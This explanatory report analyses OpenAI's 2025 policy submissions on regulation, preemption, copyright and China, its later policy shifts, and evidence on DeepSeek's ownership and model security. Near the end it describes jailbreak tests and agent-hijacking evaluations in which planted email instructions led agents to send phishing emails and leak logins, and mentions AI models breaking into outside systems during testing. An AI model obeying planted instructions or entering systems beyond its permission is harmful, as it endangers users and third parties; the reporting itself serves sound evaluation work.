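# OpenAI's 2025 policy submissions on DeepSeek, China and AI regulation

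## What OpenAI told the government between January and May 2025

OpenAI put its views on AI regulation to the US government three times in the first five months of 2025. On 13 January it published its Economic Blueprint, a policy programme. On 13 March it sent proposals to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting ideas for a national AI Action Plan. On 8 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Across all three, the company argued that the United States is in a race with China over AI, and that American developers should face light rules set by the federal government rather than by individual states.

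### The setting

Donald Trump returned to the White House a week after the Blueprint appeared. His order of 23 January revoked AI policies that he considered barriers to innovation and gave his advisers 180 days to write the Action Plan (Federal Register, 2025). The government invited public proposals until 15 March. NITRD, the federal office running the consultation, wrote in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025) that one aim of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, so the request already favoured OpenAI's position.

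On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Within days DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. In an interview that week, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, said the company was still reviewing whether DeepSeek had improperly used OpenAI's models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one (Michigan Public, 2025).

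Congress had passed no general law on AI, and states had begun to legislate. OpenAI would later single out California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September.

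OpenAI wanted Washington to adopt preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can preempt state rules by replacing them with a federal rule or by removing them without a replacement, and it matters a good deal which of the two a company wants. OpenAI most wanted to avoid prior approval, a rule under which a developer needs a government's permission before releasing a model, much as an aircraft maker needs a certificate before a new type can carry passengers. SB 1047 put duties on developers but left the decision to release with them, so it did not require prior approval.

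The other open legal question in early 2025 was whether fair use covered training AI models on copyrighted works. Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without permission or payment. Judges apply it case by case, considering factors such as how far the new use transforms the work and whether it damages the market for the original. Authors, music labels and other rightsholders had sued AI companies, including OpenAI, and most of the cases were unresolved. Meyer (2025) noted in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that Thomson Reuters had just won a case against Ross Intelligence, a legal AI startup.

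### The Economic Blueprint, 13 January

OpenAI's *AI in America* (the Blueprint) begins with a history of the car. OpenAI writes that Britain had some of the earliest cars, but its industry withered after the Red Flag Act of 1865 required a person with a flag to walk ahead of each car and capped speed at 4 miles per hour. In the United States, officials backed the switch from horses, the states built better roads, and the federal government provided a national highway system. OpenAI concludes that the federal government should do for AI what it did for cars, "including by preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules".

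The analogy is weaker than it looks. Parliament wrote the 1865 act for steam engines on roads, two decades before the first petrol cars, although the act did hold cars back until its repeal in 1896. In the United States, when Ford was building the Model T, the states largely handled vehicle registration, driver licensing and speed limits. The interstate highway program came decades later, in 1956. American carmakers thus grew up under something close to what the AI industry now calls a patchwork, where one company is subject to many differing state laws.

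OpenAI based its case for urgency on an estimated $175 billion in global funds that it said was waiting for AI projects and would "flow to China-backed projects" if the United States did not attract it. The only link on the page that explains the figure leads to an earlier OpenAI infrastructure paper, and the company gives no reason to think that investors could choose only between the United States and China-backed projects.

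The Blueprint proposes a trade on regulation. The federal government would create a "defined, voluntary pathway" for companies that develop large language models. They would work with national security agencies to design evaluations, test models and exchange information, and they would get access to expertise that only the government has, such as classified intelligence on threats. "In return, these companies would receive preemption from state-by-state regulations", but only on the types of risk those agencies handle, which in context means risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A state law on biased hiring software, for example, would seem not to be preempted. The Blueprint also gives the states "a vital role" as places to experiment with AI in education and healthcare.

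The Blueprint is not entirely deregulatory. OpenAI proposed requiring AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of computing power, and using federal purchase commitments to help pay for infrastructure. It also said developers should label all AI-generated audio and video with data on where it came from.

The January edition has a few lines on copyright. OpenAI wrote that AI should be able "to learn from universal, publicly available information, just like humans do", while the law should protect creators from unauthorized digital replicas. It added that developers in other countries make no effort to respect the owners of intellectual property, so the same content would train AI elsewhere anyway. The edition mentions neither "fair use" nor DeepSeek, and the latter omission is unsurprising a week before R1. It is a little more surprising that the 20 February edition, OpenAI's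 *AI in America* (2025), also omits DeepSeek. That update added proposals on education and job training and left the copyright passage unchanged.

### The OSTP submission, 13 March

OpenAI's fifteen-page March submission to the OSTP discusses DeepSeek's R1 model on the third page. Lehane (2025) calls R1 noteworthy "not because of its capabilities", which he rates as at best on par with several American models, but as a gauge of the competition. He compares DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and argues that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure is risky because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them. In the next sentence, which the press picked up, he writes that because DeepSeek is "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", its users give up "their privacy and security". He says Chinese law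 obliges the company to hand over user data on demand, and that DeepSeek uses this data to train more capable systems for the Party.

Lehane cites no source for his claims of subsidy and control. The only outside link in the passage is to a security analysis by Cisco, the networking company, and it supports a different claim, that DeepSeek's models more readily give instructions for illicit activities. The web summary that OpenAI (2025) published the same day does not mention DeepSeek.

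The proposals fall into five areas:

- **Regulation.** A voluntary federal partnership, with relief from state laws.
- **Export controls.** Strict limits for China, and easier access to American AI for a longer list of friendly countries.
- **Copyright.** Keeping developers' ability to train on copyrighted material.
- **Infrastructure.** Tax credits, loans, government purchase guarantees and faster permits for data centers and power lines, possibly with a national security waiver from environmental review.
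- **Government adoption.** Quicker security clearance of AI tools for federal use, a process that OpenAI put at 12 to 18 months against one to three in the commercial world, and public funding for custom national security models.

The proposals combined light regulation with a significant role for the state, since the last two areas would require a lot of public money.

The regulatory proposal expands on the trade OpenAI proposed in January. The Commerce Department would oversee a single "front door" to the federal government for American AI companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Biden administration had set up. Companies of any size could take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would get access to secure test facilities, classified threat intelligence, and "glide paths" to government contracts. The government in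 turn would learn about risks and capabilities, coordinate technical standards, and examine foreign models for back doors.

Participants would also get liability protections, which the Blueprint had not mentioned. These would include preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". The only example given is SB 1047, which had been vetoed six months earlier. Lehane does not specify how far the protections would reach, for instance whether someone harmed by a model could still sue under ordinary state law. He also describes no binding federal duty to replace the state ones. If Congress enacted the scheme as written, a participating company would be free of state frontier-safety rules and subject to federal standards only as far as it chose to be. This is in tension with Lehane's principle, three pages earlier, that developers should follow clear safety standards and be accountable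 when they don't.

To show that preemption is needed, Lehane cites "781 and counting" AI-related bills in the states that year. Meyer gives a count of 741, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Both are counts of bills that legislators had introduced, most of which never become law, and they cover AI of every sort. Meyer's example is a pair of bills in Texas and California on discrimination by AI systems, which preemption of frontier-safety rules would not affect. Lehane writes as if companies needed relief from all 781 bills, but the preemption he asks for can only cover a small share of them.

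There is also a footnote, easy to miss, in which OpenAI concedes that preemption "will require an act of Congress". OSTP could recommend it and no more. (The finished Action Plan took another route and advised keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, as ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) records.)

On copyright, the rhetoric is much stronger than the request. Lehane calls fair use for AI "a matter of national security" and predicts that if Chinese developers have unfettered data while American companies lack fair use access, "the race for AI is effectively over". He then asks the government for four things:

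1. to shape international discussions on copyright and stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms;
2. to assess how much data American AI companies can get, and whether other countries are restricting it;
3. to open up more data that the government holds or supports;
4. to monitor domestic policy debates and lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

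Lehane argues that fair use already covers AI training, and he wants the executive branch to defend that position, including in court. Meyer reported this as a call for "a clear copyright exemption for AI training", which overstates it. Lehane does complain that US statute does not clearly protect AI training, which may explain Meyer's reading, but he doesn't ask for a new statute. Since OpenAI was a defendant in some of the lawsuits over training, Lehane is in effect asking the government, in the fourth item, to take OpenAI's side in them. The January line about protecting creators from digital replicas no longer appears.

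Coverage overstated another request even more, attributing two requests to OpenAI that are not in the submission. *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), a commentary from the Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, describes OpenAI as "urging the U.S. government to ban its Chinese competitor". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, the company wanted the ban to cover governments, the military and intelligence services.

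The proposed restriction on Chinese models is in the export section. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule had sorted countries into three tiers, and only the 18 close allies in the first could import advanced American chips without a cap. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers and opening Tier I to any country that commits to "democratic AI principles" and poses a low risk of passing chips on to China. Lehane then lists security requirements that Tier I data centers "could" have to meet. One is a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and on Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". The item doesn't name DeepSeek, but Lehane accuses it of the same faults five pages earlier, so he surely means to include it. The ban would be a possible condition on Tier I data centers and would not stop an American from downloading the app. TechRadar's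 version may come from the neighboring item, which would prohibit ties with the military and intelligence services of China and other Tier III countries.

### Altman before the Senate, 8 May

Altman's prepared text, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), is the mildest of the three and mentions neither China nor regulation. He comes closest when he hopes that an American-led AI will prevail over "an authoritarian one" and briefly mentions "common-sense restrictions to prevent harm". Most of the statement is about what AI will soon do and Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centers in the United States.

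Altman gave his views on regulation in response to senators' questions, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), a lightly edited record of the hearing. He appeared with Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four whether the country needs NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards for AI. The other three said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He agreed, however, when Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had co-written a bill on the riskiest civilian uses of AI, asked whether a risk-based approach was the best way to place guardrails without stifling innovation. "That makes a lot of sense to me," he said.

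Altman's best-known answer was to the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz. Cruz said that SB 1047 would have created a "California DMV" for registering models, and wrongly said that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", when the legislature had passed it. He then asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous", Altman replied. In explaining why, he moved from prior approval to training data. He said that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules on training data that are "not competitive with the rest of the world" could make things fall apart, which repeated OpenAI's copyright argument from March. He was also nervous about anyone setting standards too early.

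In the summary above the transcript, Lima-Strong writes that Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked more narrowly about permission from a government. Altman was not against vetting itself. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked him later in the hearing about voluntary evaluations by independent experts, he called outside testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process.

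Brian Schatz, a Democrat, spoke after Cruz and said that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing the European-style preapproval Altman had condemned. He also asked whether self-regulation was sufficient for now. Altman, who had welcomed regulation at the Senate two years earlier, replied, "No, I think some policy is good". He added that policy could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this as he learned "how the world works".

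He was firmer on state laws. When Senator Cynthia Lummis asked how a patchwork of them would affect American competitiveness, he said, "I think it would be quite bad". He found it very hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules, and he wanted a single "light touch" federal framework that lets companies move fast. Lummis invited the other witnesses to disagree, and none did.

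OpenAI's position on the diffusion rule had shifted since March, when it proposed keeping the rule's three tiers and amending them. When Cruz welcomed Trump's decision to rescind the rule, Altman said he "also was glad", though he acknowledged that some constraints would be needed.

Cruz's last question was whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period", in effect a pause on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that one federal approach with a light touch and an even playing field "sounds great to me". He thus supported preemption without committing to the ten years, and he did not say what the federal approach should contain. Smith, who answered last, was more specific, saying the federal government should lead on product safety and reviews before release.

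## The argument from competition with China, and the case against it

OpenAI never set out its case as a single argument. The parts lie scattered across the Blueprint, the OSTP submission and Altman's answers to senators, with the fullest version on the third and fourth pages of the submission. In order, they go like this:

1. An authoritarian lead in AI would be bad for the world.
2. The American lead over China is narrow.
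3. State AI laws and copyright limits bind American companies but hardly touch Chinese ones.
4. The burden on American companies is large enough to affect who leads.
5. So the rules should be federal, light and mostly voluntary.

In the March submission, Lehane (2025) says DeepSeek shows that the American lead in AI "is not wide and is narrowing". He says the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and he expects Beijing to spread DeepSeek abroad through Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure program. He opposes governments using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states.

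Lehane then lists four strategic advantages that China has. China created two of them itself, through Belt and Road and its power to marshal resources quickly. He blames the other two on democracies. State laws create "regulatory arbitrage" because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Unclear or restrictive copyright law creates "copyright arbitrage" because Chinese developers probably have all the same data. He argues that strict copyright rules would handicap American labs and do little for the people who made the works.

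The fourth step gets the least support, though the conclusion depends on it. Lehane hedges twice when he writes that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements that may hinder our economic competitiveness", and he gives no estimate of the cost. He is much more certain about copyright, predicting that losing fair use would end the race.

### The best case for OpenAI

The smaller the American lead over China, the more a delay caused by regulation matters. A law that slowed American developers by three months would take away half of a six-month lead, but would hardly matter if they were five years ahead. So OpenAI needs to show only that the delay from state laws is more than trivial compared with the lead, not that the laws are ruinous.

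OpenAI combines two separate complaints, one about how many sets of rules there are and the other about how burdensome they are. Complying with fifty light regimes could still be expensive, even if a single federal regime could also be very burdensome. The complaint about number is more persuasive because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company of any size needs someone to read the law, write the reports and talk to the regulator. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that a patchwork diverts money that developers, "especially at start-ups and small companies", would do better to spend on safety. He made much the same argument in the March submission about European copyright opt-outs, which he thinks fall hardest on new entrants with limited budgets.

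This is a good argument against many state AI laws but a poor one against SB 1047, because a start-up that reached the bill's $100 million threshold could afford a compliance department. Where small companies do need relief, a state can exempt them without Congress. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), an opinion piece, says that preemption could eliminate more than 781 pending state bills "instantly". Lehane had also spoken of relief from all of them, although the preemption he described covered only rules on frontier model security.

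OpenAI's argument is stronger on classified information. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are dangerous, and the federal government keeps those details secret. In the Blueprint, OpenAI asked the federal government to share security information and resources "that it alone maintains", and to give companies access to classified computing clusters for testing. No state agency could offer this. But that shows only that the federal government should do the testing. A state doesn't need a security clearance to require companies to publish safety plans, report accidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

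One argument for voluntary cooperation is that companies may disclose more to an agency that advises them than to one that can punish them. Another is that a statute passed in early 2025 might have locked in tests that soon went out of date. The March proposal also gave companies an incentive to participate, because only participants would get preemption and the rest would still have to obey state laws.

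### The objections

Someone who believes that authoritarian AI is dangerous and that the American lead is small could just as well conclude that the United States should test its models more rigorously and secure them better. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit advocacy group, told OSTP that the United States must stay at the forefront of AI while keeping powerful systems under human control. Anthropic, the developer of Claude and one of OpenAI's main rivals, started from almost the same premises as OpenAI but asked for noticeably different policies.

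Anthropic (2025) answered the OSTP call on 6 March, a week before OpenAI, and also cited DeepSeek's R1. Its staff had found that R1 would answer most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious, though they didn't think R1 was capable enough to be a national security threat itself. OpenAI cited R1 as evidence of how close China had come, while Anthropic used it to argue that the government must be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic.

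Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, and hire people who could run them. It also wanted tighter export controls, while OpenAI wanted to let more countries buy chips freely. Anthropic asked for controls on the H20, a chip that American rules still allowed into China, and for a lower limit on the orders that middle-tier countries could place without a license. That limit was then 1,700 of the more powerful H100 chips, or about $40 million worth. Anthropic also asked for much better security at American labs, because a thief could get a frontier model without the restricted chips needed to train it. Its national security recommendations did not include preempting state law.

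OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a federal testing body, shared threat intelligence and faster security clearances. Anthropic said developers "should be required" to test if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but that the government first had to become able to gather that evidence. Since Anthropic wasn't asking for mandatory tests straight away, OpenAI could fairly reply that a voluntary program was a reasonable place to start. But this doesn't explain why state rules should give way in the meantime, or why OpenAI suggested security requirements for data centers in allied countries, including protection for model weights, and only voluntary cooperation at home. If the US lead is narrow, a theft of model weights would do as much harm in the United States as in an allied country.

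Critics also object to the trade itself. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star-Spangled AI*, a commentary on the Blueprint, David Robusto wrote that OpenAI "concedes very little and requests total preemption from state-level safety regulations in exchange". "Total" is about right for frontier safety but too strong for AI law as a whole, since the Blueprint confined preemption to the risks that national security agencies handle. Robusto liked much of the rest, including the sharing of threat information and faster permits for data centers, but objected to what OpenAI wanted in return for cooperating. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds argues that preemption is justified only when the federal standard at least matches the protection that states offer. The March proposal fails this test because it contains no binding federal standard.

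OpenAI's natural reply is the incentive mentioned above, that companies would join the federal program to avoid state law. But that incentive was very weak in March 2025. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the bill that Nguyen, in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, thought OpenAI most wanted to be free of, and no other state had a frontier safety law in force. Lehane also didn't say what a participant would have to do, so a company might have joined, done very little and kept its protection from state law.

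Another complaint is that Chinese companies ignore state laws. The same is true of American tax, labor and environmental laws, and few people would repeal those for that reason. It is also true of federal AI rules, which is a bigger problem for OpenAI's argument. A safety law passed by Congress would bind OpenAI much more tightly than a lab in Hangzhou, so the difference is a reason for lighter rules at every level, not for preferring federal rules to state ones. OpenAI has a partial answer, since the federal government can reach foreign developers through trade rules and its own purchasing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a later OpenAI policy paper, proposes something similar. Agencies would ban frontier systems, Chinese or American, from government devices unless they had gone through a recognized safety evaluation.

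Some critics reject the race framing altogether. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the mood in May 2025 to the "Missile Gap", the Cold War scare over a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. He thought the hearing made China look far more competitive than it was, although he credited the witnesses with trying to explain that America was still ahead. He was more bothered that the race had become a reason to dismiss every other worry. The usual reply, that a country can't end a race by dropping out of it, is true but doesn't justify racing without rules. If both sides are cutting corners to stay ahead, an agreement on common rules may be worth more to each of them than a small lead.

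### OpenAI's interest in the conclusion

OpenAI stood to gain from nearly everything it asked for. Preemption would lower its legal risk, and government support on fair use would help it in court. More countries in the top export tier would mean more customers, and a ban on Chinese models in those countries' data centers would remove a cheap competitor. Tax credits and purchase guarantees would help pay for its computing power, and faster clearances would let it sell to federal agencies sooner. The proposed requirement to give computing power to public universities is one of the few that would cost it anything.

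OpenAI's argument from competition with China calls for scrutiny for two reasons. OpenAI knows far better than outsiders what a state law would cost it, and in March it asked the government to act on that cost without giving a figure. It could also choose which consequences of its premises to mention. It asked for preemption of state laws, though its premises about China support binding security rules for American labs at least as well.

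None of this refutes the argument. A company that a rule would hurt is often the first to notice the rule's flaws, and the size of the American lead doesn't depend on who measures it. The critics have interests too. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and the copyright holders want to be paid. Critics can also overstate their case. Robusto said the Blueprint suggests that users should bear "primary liability" for harm, but it says only that users should be responsible for the impacts of how they use AI, and that rules must cover them as well as developers. It makes sense to check the claims OpenAI had most reason to exaggerate, that the lead is narrow and the burden is large, against evidence from other sources.

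### How OpenAI's position changed, 2023 to 2026

Critics also say that OpenAI contradicts itself, and on prior approval it did. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the United States, or the world, should have a licensing agency for powerful AI systems. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, recalls Altman saying the agency could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Such licensing is a form of prior approval, which Altman called disastrous two years later. Mowshowitz's main guess is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the new political mood in Washington.

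OpenAI's retreat began earlier, when it opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, though the bill would have required less than a license. Trump had not yet won the election and DeepSeek had not released R1, so neither event can be the whole explanation.

In August 2025 OpenAI presented California with a softer version of the argument it had made to the federal government. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He asked for exemptions for small developers, and repeated that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from the burden on their American rivals. But he also wrote that OpenAI intended to sign the EU code, which "already creates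 requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". In March he had complained that some state laws were modeled on EU regulation. If OpenAI was willing to take on similar duties voluntarily, they can't have been so heavy, and its remaining objection is to duplicated compliance work.

By October, OpenAI's argument from competition with China was mainly about electricity. In a letter to OSTP, Lehane (2025) warned of an "electron gap", since China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, faster permits and subsidies for manufacturing. He again described state-by-state processes as an obstacle, this time to power lines.

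OpenAI made a larger change on 2 June 2026, when it proposed a binding federal framework based on three state measures: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and large developers would also have to hire outside auditors every year. Companies that broke the rules would face enforceable consequences. OpenAI now opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility", although its March 2025 submission had proposed liability protections for participants.

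The most capable models would also need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks. This comes much closer to passing the test that the March proposal failed, because similar federal rules would replace the states' frontier rules. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi), Mowshowitz thought the deal could be acceptable "if details are good". OpenAI also published the paper when federal policy was already changing. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that it appeared a day after a White House order on AI security and alongside a bipartisan draft bill.

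Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism": states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress then adopts. In July he named the core elements as published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and warned states against adding much more. He modeled the plan on the tech industry's earlier campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which many privacy advocates disliked because people could not sue under them. Reverse federalism gives states a larger role than OpenAI offered them in 2025, but OpenAI still wants to decide in advance how they use it.

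Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that super PACs (political groups that can spend without limit on elections) backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm a16z are spending heavily for a national framework that would override, or preempt, state rules. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen a state law it once fought. Stan argues that these positions are consistent because both concern "who holds the pen". That seems a little too neat, since Brockman's money is not the company's and OpenAI's own June 2026 plan also ends in preemption. The real tension is over timing. If the super PACs got preemption before Congress passed binding rules, the result would look like OpenAI's March 2025 proposal rather than its June 2026 one.

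OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acts. Shah reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, that the call followed several incidents in which AI models, including OpenAI's, had got into outside systems during testing. Lehane said that AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) correctly describes a reversal, but OpenAI had already changed its position by June. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests. If a regulator could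 use these to block a model's release, they would amount to prior approval, which the June paper had ruled out.

Altman also backed a call that month from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing was not the same as stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Sixteen months earlier, he had asked senators for a light-touch framework that would let companies move fast.

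OpenAI was still worried about China. In its June paper, it called for stronger export controls to protect America's lead in computing power, and in July Lehane was still warning that a regulatory patchwork would undermine American innovation. OpenAI had kept the premises of its 2025 argument but dropped the conclusion that the rules should be mostly voluntary. That conclusion had also depended on the premise that binding safety rules would not prevent enough harm to be worth the delay. OpenAI never defended that premise in its submissions, and it could hardly have done so after its own agents had broken into other people's systems.

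OpenAI's more recent proposals go beyond testing. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, the company says it wants governments to shift incentives and help with monitoring so that safety keeps pace with capabilities, with detailed proposals to follow. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by Altman, Brockman and the company, described a plan for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. OpenAI again cites competition, since a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, but now argues that it justifies rules that bind all labs. The company has not yet said where the first limit should be.

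## What the evidence shows about DeepSeek and China

In March 2025, Lehane told the White House that the Chinese state subsidized and controlled DeepSeek and that the American lead was small. Outsiders had little evidence to check these claims against at the time. Congressional investigators, company registration records and several rounds of government testing have since provided much of what was missing. This evidence supports some of what he wrote, though often in a narrower sense than his wording suggests.

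### State money and state control

A state can control a company by owning it, directing its work or having the legal power to compel it. The case that China controls DeepSeek looks quite different for each of these.

DeepSeek's ownership was fairly clear by March 2025. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set DeepSeek up in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money, without outside investors. On paper, a partnership owned 99% of DeepSeek, and Liang held the majority of the partnership. Even House investigators, who published a hostile report on the company in April 2025, concluded that Liang controlled it. They put High-Flyer's initial funding for DeepSeek at $420 million.

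The investigators had weaker evidence of state ties. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidized innovation district in Hangzhou and has ties to state-linked hardware distributors and a government-backed laboratory. Liang had studied under a researcher who works on drone swarms. The district may have given DeepSeek cheap rent or tax breaks, but the investigators identified no payment.

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of roughly 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that the largest backer was Liang, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money, although a state chip fund had been rumored to be leading the round. State investors supplied only 2% of that round but 27% of the next, in October, which raised 105.5 billion yuan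 (about $16 billion). These percentages come from a Chinese summary, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom took part, as did the insurer China Life.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the vehicle holding the second-round money owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. If state investors supplied 27% of that money, they own a little under 5% of the company through it. But investors in both rounds paid into holding vehicles and got no voting rights, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). The only exception was the national AI fund, which stayed outside Liang's partnership in the first round. Its roughly 980 million yuan would have bought about 0.25% of the company.

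This probably doesn't count as a subsidy, which normally means money on better terms than the market offers, because Tencent and the battery maker CATL each put 10 billion yuan into the same round. State investors may bring other favors, such as government customers, but that is a guess. In a joint report from November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that China deliberately spreads open-weight models to make other countries dependent, "backed by state policy and capital". That claim is about the whole industry, so it can't confirm what Lehane wrote about DeepSeek a year and a half earlier.

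Lehane's legal argument is stronger. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to assist intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 obliges them to cooperate when the police or state security ask for data. Companies cannot challenge such demands in an independent court. But these duties bind every company in China, so in this sense Tencent is as state-controlled as DeepSeek. Lehane also claims that DeepSeek trains systems for the Party on this data. The House investigators looked closely at where the data goes and made no such finding.

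There is little public evidence that officials run DeepSeek day to day, but they do put pressure on it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that the company returned to Nvidia's chips for training after persistent technical problems. "State-controlled" is therefore accurate if it means that Beijing can compel DeepSeek, but on the public evidence it is wrong if it means that Beijing owns or manages the company. "State-subsidized" was unproven when Lehane wrote it, though "partly state-funded" would be accurate today.

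### The app and the weights

DeepSeek is both an app and an open-weight model, a distinction Lehane did not make when he wrote about its users' privacy and security. Brad Smith of Microsoft did make it at the May hearing, according to Lima-Strong's transcript. The app sends what people type to servers in China, and Smith said Microsoft did not let its employees use it because of concerns about data and propaganda. Because the model is open-weight, Microsoft had been able to alter it to remove harmful side effects and offer it to customers on its own cloud, where no data needs to go to China.

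The House investigators' evidence on privacy is about DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it stores data in China. Security researchers had found code in the web login page that linked to China Mobile, though nobody could confirm how much data went to the company. China Mobile, which US regulators barred from the American market in 2019, has since become one of DeepSeek's larger outside investors, with about 7.7% of the second round.

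CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* points out that users can alter the safety mechanisms of DeepSeek's open-weight model as well as its functions. Criminals can therefore make it stop refusing harmful requests, though Microsoft has used the same access to fix problems in the model.

The Cisco test that Lehane linked to, from January 2025, measured how often models refused harmful requests. Cisco's researchers took 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection that covers cybercrime, misinformation and other illegal activities, and applied an automated jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety training. R1 complied with all 50. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 complied with 96% and OpenAI's own GPT-4o with 86%. Lehane described DeepSeek's laxity as "a reflection of how the CCP views violations of American IP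 rights". Cisco's results give that explanation little support, because two American models also complied with most of the requests.

The US government's tests better support the security complaint. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow the planted instructions, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and leaked login details. DeepSeek's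 models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so these results don't show what the app does with data. They matter most to a business that wants to build on the model. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, which suggests that openness alone doesn't explain the difference.

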